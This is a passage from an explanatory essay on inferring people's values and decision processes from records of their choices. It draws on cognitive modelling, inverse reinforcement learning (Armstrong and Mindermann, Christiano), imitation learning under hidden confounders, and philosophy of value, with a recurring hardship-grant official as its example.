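For real people, the models perform about equally well. The 0.01 difference in the second study is small compared with the variation from person to person (a standard deviation of about 0.05), and it disappears in another version of the two-stage model.

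One likely reason is that few of the pairs could make the models' predictions differ. In the first study, patients had 0, 1 or 2 dependents, so the only difference between a person who counts dependents and one who cares only whether a patient has any is whether the second dependent matters to them. The researchers also generated most pairs at random, and in many of them one patient would have been well ahead by either method.

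The simulated deciders did not use straight lines, and the two-stage model did better on them, but for the decider in the worked example the difference was only 0.76 to 0.74. A perfect copy of that decider's rule would also make many wrong predictions, because the random number settles every tie and overturns a one-point lead 16% of the time. When choices contain this much chance, a model can have the wrong rule and lose very little accuracy.

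Two models can be equally accurate and make different predictions. If each is right on 90% of pairs of patients, they could disagree on as many as 20%. In a hospital, the choice of model would decide which patient in those pairs got the kidney, and the hospital couldn't use accuracy to choose between the models.

A large gap in accuracy is a good reason to reject a model as a predictor, but it is weaker evidence about how people think. Decision trees, which predict a choice through a series of yes-or-no questions, scored only 0.83 and 0.79 on the two groups of real people. Some of those people may well have been asking themselves yes-or-no questions, since a tree can also score poorly when it has too few examples to learn the thresholds.

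### Is the two-stage model faithful to how people think?

Cousins and colleagues call their models "cognitively faithful", which is a claim about process fidelity. Their best evidence is that the model recovered the simulated decider's thresholds for dependents and waiting time, which anyone can see by plotting the editing rules. This is a real advantage over logistic regression, which could not have shown the thresholds, but it establishes only that the method can find a threshold when there is one. All five simulated deciders used shortcuts, so the test does not measure how often the method would report a threshold for someone who simply added up weighted numbers.

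In the model fitted to one real participant's choices, whether a patient has any dependents matters much more than how many, and years of life matter only when a patient has none. A person might describe their reasoning this way in an interview, but the researchers did not check the description with the participant. The model predicted the participant's choices only slightly more accurately than logistic regression did (0.78 against 0.76), and either figure could shift by about 0.04 depending on which choices the researchers held back for testing.

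Asking people how they made their choices would have helped, but it would not have established how they reasoned. In the larger experiment on changing answers, Keswani and colleagues asked people who had finished all five sessions how important each feature had been. The people with the steadiest answers tended to report more features as important than their fitted models used. They may have misjudged themselves, like the judge in Hoffman's study whose stated weights differed from the fitted ones. The models may also have misrepresented people's reasoning, because they were logistic regressions.

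A more basic problem is that the formula rules out some of the reasoning people described. It scores each patient before comparing them, but some shortcuts work only on the difference between two patients. Seven of the 20 people interviewed dismissed small differences. P18, for example, ignored a two-year difference in waiting time. To treat 1 year the same as 3, and 3 the same as 5, the editing rule has to give all three the same points. The model must then treat 1 year and 5 years as equal, although a person who ignores small differences may care a great deal about a large one.

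The simulated decider in the worked example does not quite fit either. It gives one point for more years of life, however large the difference, so 12 years beats 8 by one point, 8 beats 4 by one point, and 12 also beats 4 by one point. If each patient were scored separately, 12 would have to beat 4 by two points.

Tallying causes more serious trouble. Suppose three patients have no criminal record and differ as follows:

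| Patient | Dependents | Years of life gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 15 | 3 |

Someone who chooses whichever patient is ahead on more features can prefer patient A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can produce these preferences, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. One of the five simulated decision-makers chose this way, and it was the only one whose choices the two-stage model did not predict better than both logistic regression and a neural network.

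Cousins and colleagues accept that real people break their axioms. They say the axioms describe the process a person would ideally follow, and they leave open whether an AI system should copy that process or the one the person actually uses. "Faithful" is therefore too strong a word for their model. The model can express more of the shortcuts people report than a linear formula can, in a form people can read and dispute, and it predicts at least as well. The researchers have not yet tested whether a particular person uses the shortcuts the model displays.

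### Asking questions on which the explanations disagree

A better test would use cases where the candidate models give different answers. To find out whether someone counts dependents or only checks whether a patient has any, a researcher could take a pair of patients the person finds nearly equal, change one patient's dependents from 1 to 3, and ask several times on different days. The researcher could learn more from a few dozen questions like this than from hundreds of random pairs.

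*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) automates this approach with AutoCog, a system of language-model agents. The agents start with two theories of how people choose, each written as a short program. They design an experiment in which the theories predict different choices, collect answers, and rewrite whichever theory did worse. The participants choose between two products using ratings from experts, some of whom are more reliable than others.

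The researchers first ran AutoCog on simulated choices, so they knew the true method. It was either tallying, a weighted sum, or "take-the-best", which means following the most reliable expert whose ratings of the two products differ. When the simulated choices contained no random errors, the better of the two final theories predicted them so well that the researchers could not statistically distinguish it from the true method. But when a language model rated how closely the final theories' mechanisms matched the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1, the average was only 0.70. It fell to 0.60 when the researchers replaced half the choices with coin flips. These ratings are rough and include the worse theory from each run, but they suggest that even with well-chosen questions, researchers can predict a person's choices more reliably than they can identify the method behind them.

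AutoCog then ran ten experiments on 250 people and finished with two theories. Under the first, everybody uses a weighted sum, but people differ in how steeply their weights rise with an expert's reliability. Someone with nearly flat weights will look like a tallier, and someone with very steep weights will seem to follow only the best expert. Under the second, people switch between following the best expert and using a weighted sum, sometimes from one choice to the next. Both theories describe people in general, and a single person's record would provide far less data for choosing between them. Telling them apart would take questions on which they predict different choices, and a file of ordinary cases like Pettifer's would contain those only by luck.

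## Would a complete record of someone's choices reveal their values?

Questions can separate two explanations of a person's choices only if the explanations predict different answers. In the "easy goal inference problem" posed by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, an investigator has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The investigator has to use the table to work out, at least roughly, what the person wants. The problem is easy only in that it removes the practical obstacles, and Christiano considered it wide open.

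A complete policy is a table of what someone would do in every situation. Pettifer's would cover every request anyone could send her, on good days and bad, and a program that looked up her answers would imitate her perfectly. But suppose she refuses households that write rude letters, when she would have granted a polite request on the same facts. The table would show the same refusals whether she believes courtesy should count or wants polite and rude households alike to have water but loses her temper.

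### Splitting a policy into values and a planner

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. It reverses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward its designers specified. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and here it represents what the person values.

Most methods assume that people choose the best action, apart from random slips. A common version turns the value v of each action into a probability:

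P(a) = e^v(a) / Σ e^v(b), where the sum runs over all the available actions b

If refusing a request is worth 4 and granting it is worth the household's score, this is the logistic formula that the water department could fit to Pettifer's files. So anyone who reads the formula's weights as her values assumes that her mistakes are random. But mistakes caused by a bad temper aren't random, because it pushes her the same way every time.

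Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They split a person's policy, π, into a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The planner is whatever turns the person's values into actions, including their biases and mistakes. A planner and reward fit the person if running the planner on the reward gives their policy, p(R) = π. Like Christiano, they assumed that the investigator knows π perfectly.

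Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces Pettifer's decisions whatever she values. With that planner, she could want free water for everyone or an empty reservoir and would still decide every request as she does now.

A small example shows how little the policy reveals about the values behind it. Two households have identical finances, but one sends a polite letter and the other a rude one. Pettifer grants the polite request and refuses the rude one. The table applies three constructions from Armstrong and Mindermann's paper to these two choices.

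| Explanation | Polite: grant | Polite: refuse | Rude: grant | Rude: refuse | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants what she does | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the action with the higher value |
| She wants the opposite | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the action with the lower value |
| She wants nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grants polite requests and refuses rude ones, whatever the values |

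All three explanations predict both decisions correctly, though nobody would believe the last two. The temper explanation also fits. It gives granting a value of 1 and refusing a value of 0 for both households, and the planner chooses the option with the higher value unless the letter is rude. The reverse explanation fits too, in which Pettifer wants both households to go without water and a polite letter causes her to grant it by mistake.

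A program could adopt one of these sets of values and pursue it without mistakes. If Pettifer wants what she chooses, the program grants the polite request and refuses the rude one. If she wants the opposite, it grants the rude request and refuses the polite one. Under the temper explanation it grants both, and under its mirror image it refuses both. These are the only four ways to answer the two letters, and her choices don't rule out any of them.

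Researchers already knew that different rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, multiplying every value by ten changes no decisions, but this ambiguity is harmless because the person's priorities stay in the same order. Other ambiguities disappear after observing a rational agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe can remain even then, because a planner that ignores values can fit the agent's behaviour in any environment.

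### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

The natural reply is that some of these explanations are absurd, and a sensible investigator would choose the simplest one that fits. This works in much of science. For example, many curves can pass through the same ten points, but if a straight line also does, people reasonably prefer it.

Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the person's whole policy, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of that policy. "She wants nothing" is barely longer than that, because it adds only one line to the policy, which makes the program ignore values. "She wants what she does" adds a line that awards 1 point to each action she takes.

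Simplicity is not enough to establish the temper explanation, even if it is the shortest way to generate her decisions. Adding a short instruction to discard the values but keep the decisions turns it into the explanation that she wants nothing, which is therefore almost as short.

This part of the argument depends on a computer language that can express such instructions briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation of Pettifer was a single character, but they would already have to know that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that a realistic explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong every bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account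 of those buyers would need the size of the effect for each product. The claim that realistic explanations are longer is plausible, but they offered it only as a conjecture.

The mirror images are a more serious problem, because they don't depend on the conjecture. A programmer can turn any explanation into its opposite by adding two minus signs, one to the values and one to the planner. A benevolent Pettifer with a temper is therefore about as simple an explanation as a malevolent Pettifer with a weakness for good manners, so a preference for simplicity gives no reason to choose one over the other.

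Armstrong and Mindermann also asked how badly a program could do if it acted for someone whose values it did not know. They measured this by regret, the difference between the reward the program earns and the most it could have earned. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they showed that for any policy the program follows, there is some reward function R for which

regret(policy, R) ≥ ½ × the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function

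Suppose values in the two-letter example run from −1 to 1. A program that gives the worst answer to both letters can lose 2 points on each, or 4 in total. If it tosses a coin for each letter, its expected loss is at most 2, and no other policy can guarantee a smaller loss. So without any assumptions about Pettifer's planner, a program with her complete record can guarantee no better result than a coin toss. This is a worst case, and a typical guess about her values could do better.

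### Why she is still predictable

Someone could still predict Pettifer's decisions without knowing her values. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument assumes that the investigator already has perfect predictions, and every explanation of the two letters leads to the same predictions. If the department only wants requests handled as she handled them, it doesn't need to determine her values.

The difficulty arises when someone wants a program to make better decisions than she did. Christiano argued that researchers then cannot assume a more accurate model is a better one, because a perfectly accurate model of a person only copies the person. To depart from the record in the right places, the program needs an account of the person's mistakes, which is why he called the error model "the main affair". The department would need to decide whether refusing rude letters was a mistake before building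 a program to avoid it.

Choosing the program that predicts best can even favour one that gets the person's values wrong. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A program based on the theory that this person enjoys boring tasks will be right 99% of the time. A program based on the person's real goal could be right every day, but a few small errors about how the person pursues it would make it less accurate than the first. They add that a good understanding of the goal might also help with finer predictions, such as which boring tasks the person picks. That advantage would show up only if the record included those details.

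### Assuming how people go wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann did not conclude that inferring values is hopeless. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a reasonable choice or a plausible thing to want. A researcher can write some of them into a program.

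Steinhardt and Evans simulated an example that shows how much the choice of assumption matters. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last day. They applied two methods to the same record of her choices. One is based on the assumption that she is rational apart from random slips. After she has relaxed for six days, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper, because a rational person who cared would have started on the first day. The other allows for the possibility that she gives too much weight to immediate discomfort, as procrastinators do, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

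Mistaken beliefs cause a similar problem. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a method that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. Likewise, if Pettifer grants a request because of a forged doctor's note, a method that assumes she knew about the forgery will infer that she favors forgers.

No account of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong one does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached two different answers. They first proved that a tiny error in the assumed model of a person can produce an enormous error in the inferred values. But to get this result, they had to give the imaginary person odd habits at exactly the actions in the data, which they thought unlikely in practice. Under a smoother model of behaviour, they proved that

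expected error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

The error in the values is the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters. The error in the model is the average difference between the assumed and actual probabilities of the person's actions, measured by KL divergence. The constant c is larger when the person's choices respond more sharply to changes in their values. If researchers halve the error in their model of the person, they also halve the upper limit on the error in the values.

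This is encouraging for someone who already has roughly the right account of Pettifer's mistakes. It does not help anyone decide between courtesy and temper, because Hong and colleagues assumed that the correct model of a person would single out the correct values. A small error in the values also does not guarantee good behaviour, because it can have large consequences in some settings.

Current methods still rely on strong assumptions. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to learn what each value means in practice and how much weight a particular agent gives it. Their method assumes that the agent acts mainly on its values and combines them in a weighted sum. They tested it on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers choosing routes through a road network based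 on Shanghai's. Real people may not fit these assumptions, and many of the people interviewed about kidney patients did not describe a weighted sum.

Christiano accepted that simple assumptions are good enough in narrow areas such as driving. A driver's aim and most of a driver's mistakes are fairly obvious. Christiano doubted that such assumptions would also work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. Hardship grants probably fall in between. Most people would call it a mistake when Pettifer misreads a meter, but they might not agree about the rude letters.

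The department could ask Pettifer. If she said that she regretted refusing those households, most people would treat the refusals as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that such answers also shift. Even the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values, and people are partly blind to their own biases. Her answer would still be useful evidence, but the department would have to assume that her later regret reflects her values better than her original decisions did.

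### Learning the mistakes from data

A program might learn people's biases instead of relying on guesses about them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people who moved around small grids with biases the researchers had chosen. A neural network modelled how these people planned, and the program adjusted the network and the estimated rewards together until they reproduced the behaviour.

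Rohin Shah said in an interview with Daniel Filan that, without further assumptions, the program found a planner and a reward that together produced the right behaviour, but the reward was close to arbitrary. An agent that pursued it earned about zero on average, as it would have with a reward picked at random. This is what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

The researchers then tried two ways of supplying the missing information. In one, they gave the program the true rewards for half the tasks. It learned the simulated person's biases from those tasks and used them to infer the rewards in the rest. In the other, they trained the network to plan perfectly before it saw any behaviour, then adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour. Because it started from perfect planning, the network was likely to become a planner with a few faults rather than one that did the opposite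 of what the person wanted.

The results were mixed. Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network only approximates planning, and replacing an exact planner with the network made the inferred rewards worse by much more than learning the biases improved them. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, researchers would need to combine flexible learning with existing knowledge of human biases. Better networks might reduce the approximation error, but researchers would still need an assumption such as near-perfect planning or known rewards.

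In Pettifer's case, the department would need some decisions where it already knew what she wanted. It might use emergencies, where she surely wants a family with a newborn to have water, and see what mistakes she makes under pressure. It would then have to assume that she makes the same mistakes with ordinary requests. Shah said he could not formalize the assumption that a planner stays "the same" across situations, because one planner can always contain a separate instruction for each situation.

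### Borrowing what language models know about people

Language models seem to offer a way around the problem. They are trained on an enormous amount of writing by and about people, including novels, advice columns and arguments about who behaved badly. They may have picked up people's shared normative assumptions from this writing, without anyone having to state them explicitly.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested what several models assume about people by asking the models to predict which of two gambles people had chosen in 9,831 problems. For example, someone might choose between a certain $5 and a 60% chance of $10. The second option has a higher expected value ($10 × 0.6 = $6), but plenty of people would take the certain $5.

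When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with choosing the higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. More capable models tended to predict more rational choices, with the same correlation at 0.57 for the small Llama 3 model and 0.80 for the larger one. GPT-4o's predictions still matched people's choices better than expected value alone did, with a correlation of 0.61. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were closer to what people had done.

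Liu and colleagues also tested how models infer preferences from choices. They showed the models pairs of decisions about sweets and asked which decision was stronger evidence that the person liked a particular sweet. For example, taking one sweet instead of two others suggests a stronger liking than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such decisions correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking, which closely matched the ranking they should give if everybody chose rationally.

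GPT-4o seems to have learned to overestimate how rational people are, as people themselves do when they interpret one another. A program that relied on this assumption would tend to treat a consistent mistake as a preference, and might conclude that Pettifer values courtesy. Gambles and sweets are abstract, though, and Liu and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to real settings. A language model that reads an angry note in a file has much more information.

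The tests on sweets date from spring 2024 and used models that are now old. Later evidence is mostly consistent with their results. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compared language models with people in experiments from operations management, such as deciding how much stock to order. The models reproduced many human biases, but their decisions were, on average, closer to the best possible ones than people's were.

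Its forecasting results were more mixed. The experiment measured how strongly forecasters react to new data, where the ideal reaction is 0 in a stable market and 0.94 in an unstable one. People scored 0.59 and 0.89. All the models reacted less than people did, so they were closer to the ideal in the stable market but further from it in the unstable one. "More rational" is therefore a rough description of how the models differ from people.

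Training can correct much of this when the goal is prediction. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz fine-tuned a language model on the same collection of gambles, and it predicted people's choices about as well as models built for that purpose. A model fine-tuned on Pettifer's decisions could learn to predict that she would refuse rude letters, but the training would add no evidence about whether she was right to refuse them.

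### When the situation changes

Christiano's table includes every future situation, so it would predict what Pettifer would do in a drought or under a new law. The department's files show only how she behaved in the conditions of the past eleven years, so predictions from them become uncertain when those conditions change.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how uncertain predictions of an agent's behaviour in new settings become in a favourable case. They studied AI agents, not people. They assumed that an observer knows the agent's goal, that the agent always chooses what it expects to work best, and that it has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the setting where the observer watched it. The observer does not know what the agent believes would happen in other settings.

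In their example, an AI system has to choose between two treatments and picks B, which works for 60% of patients, over A, which works for 40%. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the original patients already had. The table shows two sets of beliefs that the system might hold about the treatments' success rates, both consistent with everything the observer has seen.

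| Setting and beliefs | Treatment A | Treatment B | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either set of beliefs | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, first set of beliefs | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, second set of beliefs | 80% | 40% | A |

The record does limit what the system might believe. Among the 40% of patients who already had the fixed blood pressure, B worked for everyone and A worked for half, which gives B a lead of 20 percentage points across all patients. The second drug would change the blood pressure of the other 60%, and nothing in the record shows how the system thinks they would respond. Those patients could add up to 60 points to B's lead or take up to 60 away, so the system might believe that B is anywhere from 40 points worse to 80 points better.

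If 90% of the original patients had already had that blood pressure, and B's lead among them was still worth 20 points, the remaining 10% could not have reversed it. The observer could be sure that the agent would choose B. So predictions are safer when the new conditions were already common in the record. Watching the agent in several settings can also narrow the range. But Bellot and colleagues proved that the observer cannot rule out any decision if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how.

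The range can only be wider for a person. Pettifer does not always choose what she expects to work best, and nobody has a list of her aims. Bellot and colleagues found that an agent's behaviour in the old setting puts no limit on what it will do in the new one if the observer assumes nothing about how the agent's real goal relates to the measured one.

Economists have a similar problem when they predict how people will respond to a policy that nobody has tried. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys their methods alongside those of computer scientists. In one example, Denmark had long taxed new cars heavily, but the taxes had changed too little for researchers to learn from past changes how drivers would respond to a cut. Researchers instead inferred drivers' preferences from the cars they bought and sold, then simulated lower car taxes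 with higher petrol taxes. The simulations suggested that this could leave most people better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce pollution.

Such predictions depend on having the right reward function, and many can fit the same behaviour even when everyone agrees on the planner. Rawat and Rust give a formula for producing them:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected value of h in the next situation) − h(s)

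r is the original reward for taking action a in situation s, and β is the weight the person gives to the next period compared with this one. The function h can assign any bonus to each situation. The new reward adds the expected bonus for the next situation in advance, then subtracts the bonus when the person arrives there. Over time the bonuses cancel out, so the person's best decisions stay the same.

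When water use jumps, Pettifer sends a repair crew, which fixes the leak. She may do this because she values stopping leaks. But an analyst can move the reward from stopping the leak to sending the crew by choosing h to match the value of a fixed leak. Under either reward, she will send a crew every time. The predictions differ if the city hires a contractor whose crews never turn up. She will then look for another plumber if she values stopping leaks, but keep sending crews if sending them is what she values.

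Watching her under both contractors would separate these two rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments can identify a person's rewards, up to a constant that affects no decision. The proof assumes the planner is known, so it does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, but it shows why recording choices in different environments reveals more about a person's rewards than recording more choices in the same one.

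Some predictions are reliable even if the rewards remain ambiguous. If the city's pipes get older and leak twice as often, both accounts of Pettifer predict that she will send about twice as many crews. The department could use her record to budget for ageing pipes without knowing what she values, but it could not use the record to predict what she would do about a contractor who never came.

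## What is lost when the experience behind a decision is not in the record?

Christiano's imaginary table covers everything a person could notice, but a real file holds only what somebody wrote down. Pettifer may have heard a tremor in an applicant's voice and granted the request without mentioning it. Better record-keeping could capture that detail. The file also omits the years of such conversations that taught her how much a tremor should count, and philosophers have long disputed whether any record could capture what she learned from them. Her files end on the day she retires, but she would have kept learning and changing her mind, and no record could capture what she would have learned after that.

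### Facts that nobody wrote down

Suppose an official in another city interviews every applicant in person. The official approves 90% of those who seem credible and 10% of the rest, and half the applicants fall into each group. The file shows only income and the decision, and income has nothing to do with credibility. At any level of income, the share of applicants approved is

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%

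An imitator trained on these files learns to give every applicant a 50% chance of approval. This matches the overall approval rate exactly, and new files from the same office would confirm it. But the imitator cannot distinguish the applicants the official would approve from those the official would reject, so it agrees with the official only half the time. A colleague who sat in on the interviews could predict the decision correctly 90% of the time.

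Even the imitator's total number of approvals will be wrong when the mix of applicants changes. If a charity starts helping people with strong cases to apply, the official will approve more applicants, but the imitator will not.

| Applicants who seem credible | Official approves | Imitator approves |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 74% | 50% |

Asking the official to decide old files again, as the water department could ask Pettifer to do, would be misleading here. The official would have only the income to go on, so the second answers would bear little relation to the first, and an analyst might conclude that the decisions were mostly noise. The test has to repeat the interview too. If the official interviewed the same people again and formed the same impressions, the first and second decisions would match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

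In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020) worked out when an imitator can do as well as an expert who has more information. In one example, the imitator learns to drive from drone footage of a motorway. Drivers slow down when they see the brake lights of the car in front, but the footage, shot from above, doesn't show those lights. The lights are an unobserved confounder, a hidden cause that affects both what the expert does and how well it turns out.

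Zhang and colleagues' method starts with a diagram of what causes what. The analyst checks whether the recorded cues block every route by which a hidden cause connects the decision with its result. If they do, an imitator that copies how often the expert makes each decision given those cues will get equally good results on average. If the official's approvals had depended only on mood, tossing a coin would have produced grants no worse than the official's. But suppose the credible applicants are the ones who really need help. The official then makes the right decision 90% of the time and the imitator 50%. Zhang and colleagues proved that when the check fails, the diagram alone cannot guarantee successful imitation, though more detailed numerical knowledge sometimes makes it possible. The analyst still has to draw the diagram, and cannot learn from the files about a cause that nobody recorded.

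Adding information to the record can make an imitator worse. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. An imitator whose input includes the dashboard may learn to brake whenever the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded driving very well, but in a real car the imitator would never start to brake, because the light stays off until the brake is pressed. The researchers also added the player's previous action to the picture in several video games, and imitators trained on those pictures played worse than those trained on the original pictures. They addressed this by training one program that could work from any subset of the cues, then finding the right subset by consulting the expert or testing the program in the game.

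The same thing could happen at the official's office. Suppose people reapply every month, and the file now includes last month's decision. Someone approved last month has a 90% chance of being credible, so the official approves them again 82% of the time, compared with 18% for someone refused last month. An imitator that repeats last month's decision will match the official on 82% of the old files, up from 50%, and its builders will see that as an improvement.

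Then the model takes over from the official. It has no useful information about a new applicant, so its first decision is a coin toss. The next month it repeats the decision in the file, as it would have if the official had made it. A credible applicant refused in the first month is then refused every month, whereas the official would refuse the same person only 10% of the time.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse this error in sequence models, which include language models. A sequence model can treat its own earlier output as evidence about the world, although that output contains no new information. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, found that imitators trained only on an expert's records tend to repeat themselves. Imitators that also practised in the setting itself could recover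 from their early mistakes if later events revealed the hidden fact. The department could let an imitator make trial decisions while the official was still there to correct them. This would help only if evidence of credibility, such as whether the applicant kept to a payment plan, eventually reached the file.

### Knowing what the facts amount to

Even if the department recorded everything, including every telephone call and every face at the counter, an imitator with all of Pettifer's facts would still need to know what to make of them. The philosopher John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that nobody can write this knowledge down as a set of rules. He describes a kind person as reliably sensitive to what a situation requires, and holds that however carefully someone turns that sensitivity into a code, applying it mechanically will sometimes be plainly wrong.

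Pettifer's formula gives 2 points for a doctor's note. Suppose a doctor writes that the patient has moved into a hospice and the house is empty. That note is a reason to refuse the grant. An analyst could add an exception for empty houses, but the next applicant's daughter may be about to move into the empty house so she can visit the hospice every day. If McDowell is right, no list of exceptions would be complete, and Pettifer doesn't need one because she understands what the grants are for.

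McDowell also thought that weighing is often the wrong description of good judgment. When a good person misses a party to comfort a friend in trouble, the party's attractions are no reason at all to leave, rather than a reason that was outweighed. McDowell called such considerations "silenced". Someone who observed only that one evening couldn't tell whether the person had weighed the party against staying or had never counted it as a reason to leave.

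Jackson, Pettit and Smith replied to this line of thought in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn words such as "kind" and "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases with a good deal of agreement. They could hardly do this unless the cases shared a pattern, however complicated. If there is a pattern, a machine might learn it even though nobody can state it. This is a serious problem for using McDowell's argument against imitators. A fine-tuned language model might well handle the hospice note correctly even if nobody wrote an exception for it.

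A defender of McDowell can answer that the cases look alike only to someone who shares the concern behind them, so a learner without that concern will eventually go wrong. This answer was stronger before machines learned from enormous amounts of writing by people who have such concerns. It now amounts to a testable prediction that imitators will fail on cases unlike those they have seen, and it gives no reason to think they must fail on ordinary cases.

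### Choices that the weights do not settle

Sometimes Pettifer understands two cases perfectly well and still can't rank them. Suppose the budget has room for one more grant. One request is from a family with a small child, two months behind. The other is from a dialysis patient, three months behind, with a doctor's note. Both score 5 on her formula, and she can't choose between them. Then she learns that the patient is really four months behind. The formula now puts the patient ahead by 6 to 5, but she is as torn as before. This means the two claims weren't exactly equal to begin with, because any small addition would then have decided the matter.

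In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang used this kind of argument to conclude that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. She called this relation parity. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she argued that someone facing such a choice can create a new reason by committing to one option. If Pettifer chooses the child, she becomes an official who puts children first, which gives her a reason to keep doing so. An analyst would read the same decision as evidence of how she already weighed the options.

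John Broome had offered an explanation in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997) that requires no new relation between values. Perhaps "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not, and losing one more hair doesn't settle the question. Pettifer's two requests may be a similar borderline case, which would explain why an extra month of arrears doesn't settle the choice between them.

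If Broome is right, an imitator could toss a coin in these cases without losing anything of Pettifer's. If Chang is right, a coin toss would leave out her commitment, and the imitator would have nothing from this case to draw on in the next hard one. Exact weights are too precise on either account. Some of the kidney pairs that people answered differently on different days may have been hard choices in this sense.

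### Experiences that change the weights

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that teach people something they can't learn any other way, as a first taste of durian does, and also change what they care about. Having a child usually does both. Paul argued that people cannot rationally decide whether to have a child by estimating how much they would value it, because they don't know what it will be like for them and becoming a parent may change their values.

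Suppose that halfway through Pettifer's eleven years, her mother goes on dialysis, and Pettifer drives her to the clinic three times a week. Before this, Pettifer gave a doctor's note 1 point. Afterward, she gives it 3. None of the files mentions her mother. A formula fitted to all 6,000 requests would put the weight near 2, which she never used. Splitting the files by date could reveal the change but not the reason. The department would not know whether she had learned something important about kidney disease or had stopped being impartial.

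Richard Pettigrew objected in *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (2015) that not knowing how much one will value something is ordinary uncertainty, and that other people's experience is evidence about it. If 70% of similar people come to value parenthood at 10 and the other 30% at 2, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, which a person can use like any other expected value. This seems right as advice to someone making the choice. An imitator could likewise estimate how nursing a parent changes officials in general. But Pettifer might differ from most of them, and the more the imitator relies on other people's experience, the less it models her.

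### Change after the record ends

The department can at least look for changes that happened while Pettifer was still deciding requests. It has no evidence about how she would have revised her rules or whether her views would have changed after she retired.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review by Auriemma and colleagues, which found that most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stay stable even when their health changes. However, about 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably.

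Some of these changes come from learning a fact. Meier and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences to be resuscitated*, found that among 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 and over, those who thought resuscitation worked better than it does were more likely to want it. A model that copied their answers perfectly would also copy the effects of this mistake, though some respondents would presumably have answered differently after talking with a doctor.

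Other changes come from living through something. For *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities. More than half of those with serious, lasting disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent, although outsiders tend to assume that such lives are miserable. So a healthy person who says paralysis would be unbearable may be sincere but wrong about what they would think after a year of it.

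### Deciding for a patient who cannot speak

Hospitals face all these gaps when somebody else has to decide about treatment for a patient who is unconscious or severely confused. In many countries this person, called a surrogate and usually a close relative, has to use substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates this standard into the factual question of what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances if able, and the moral claim that others should act on that answer.

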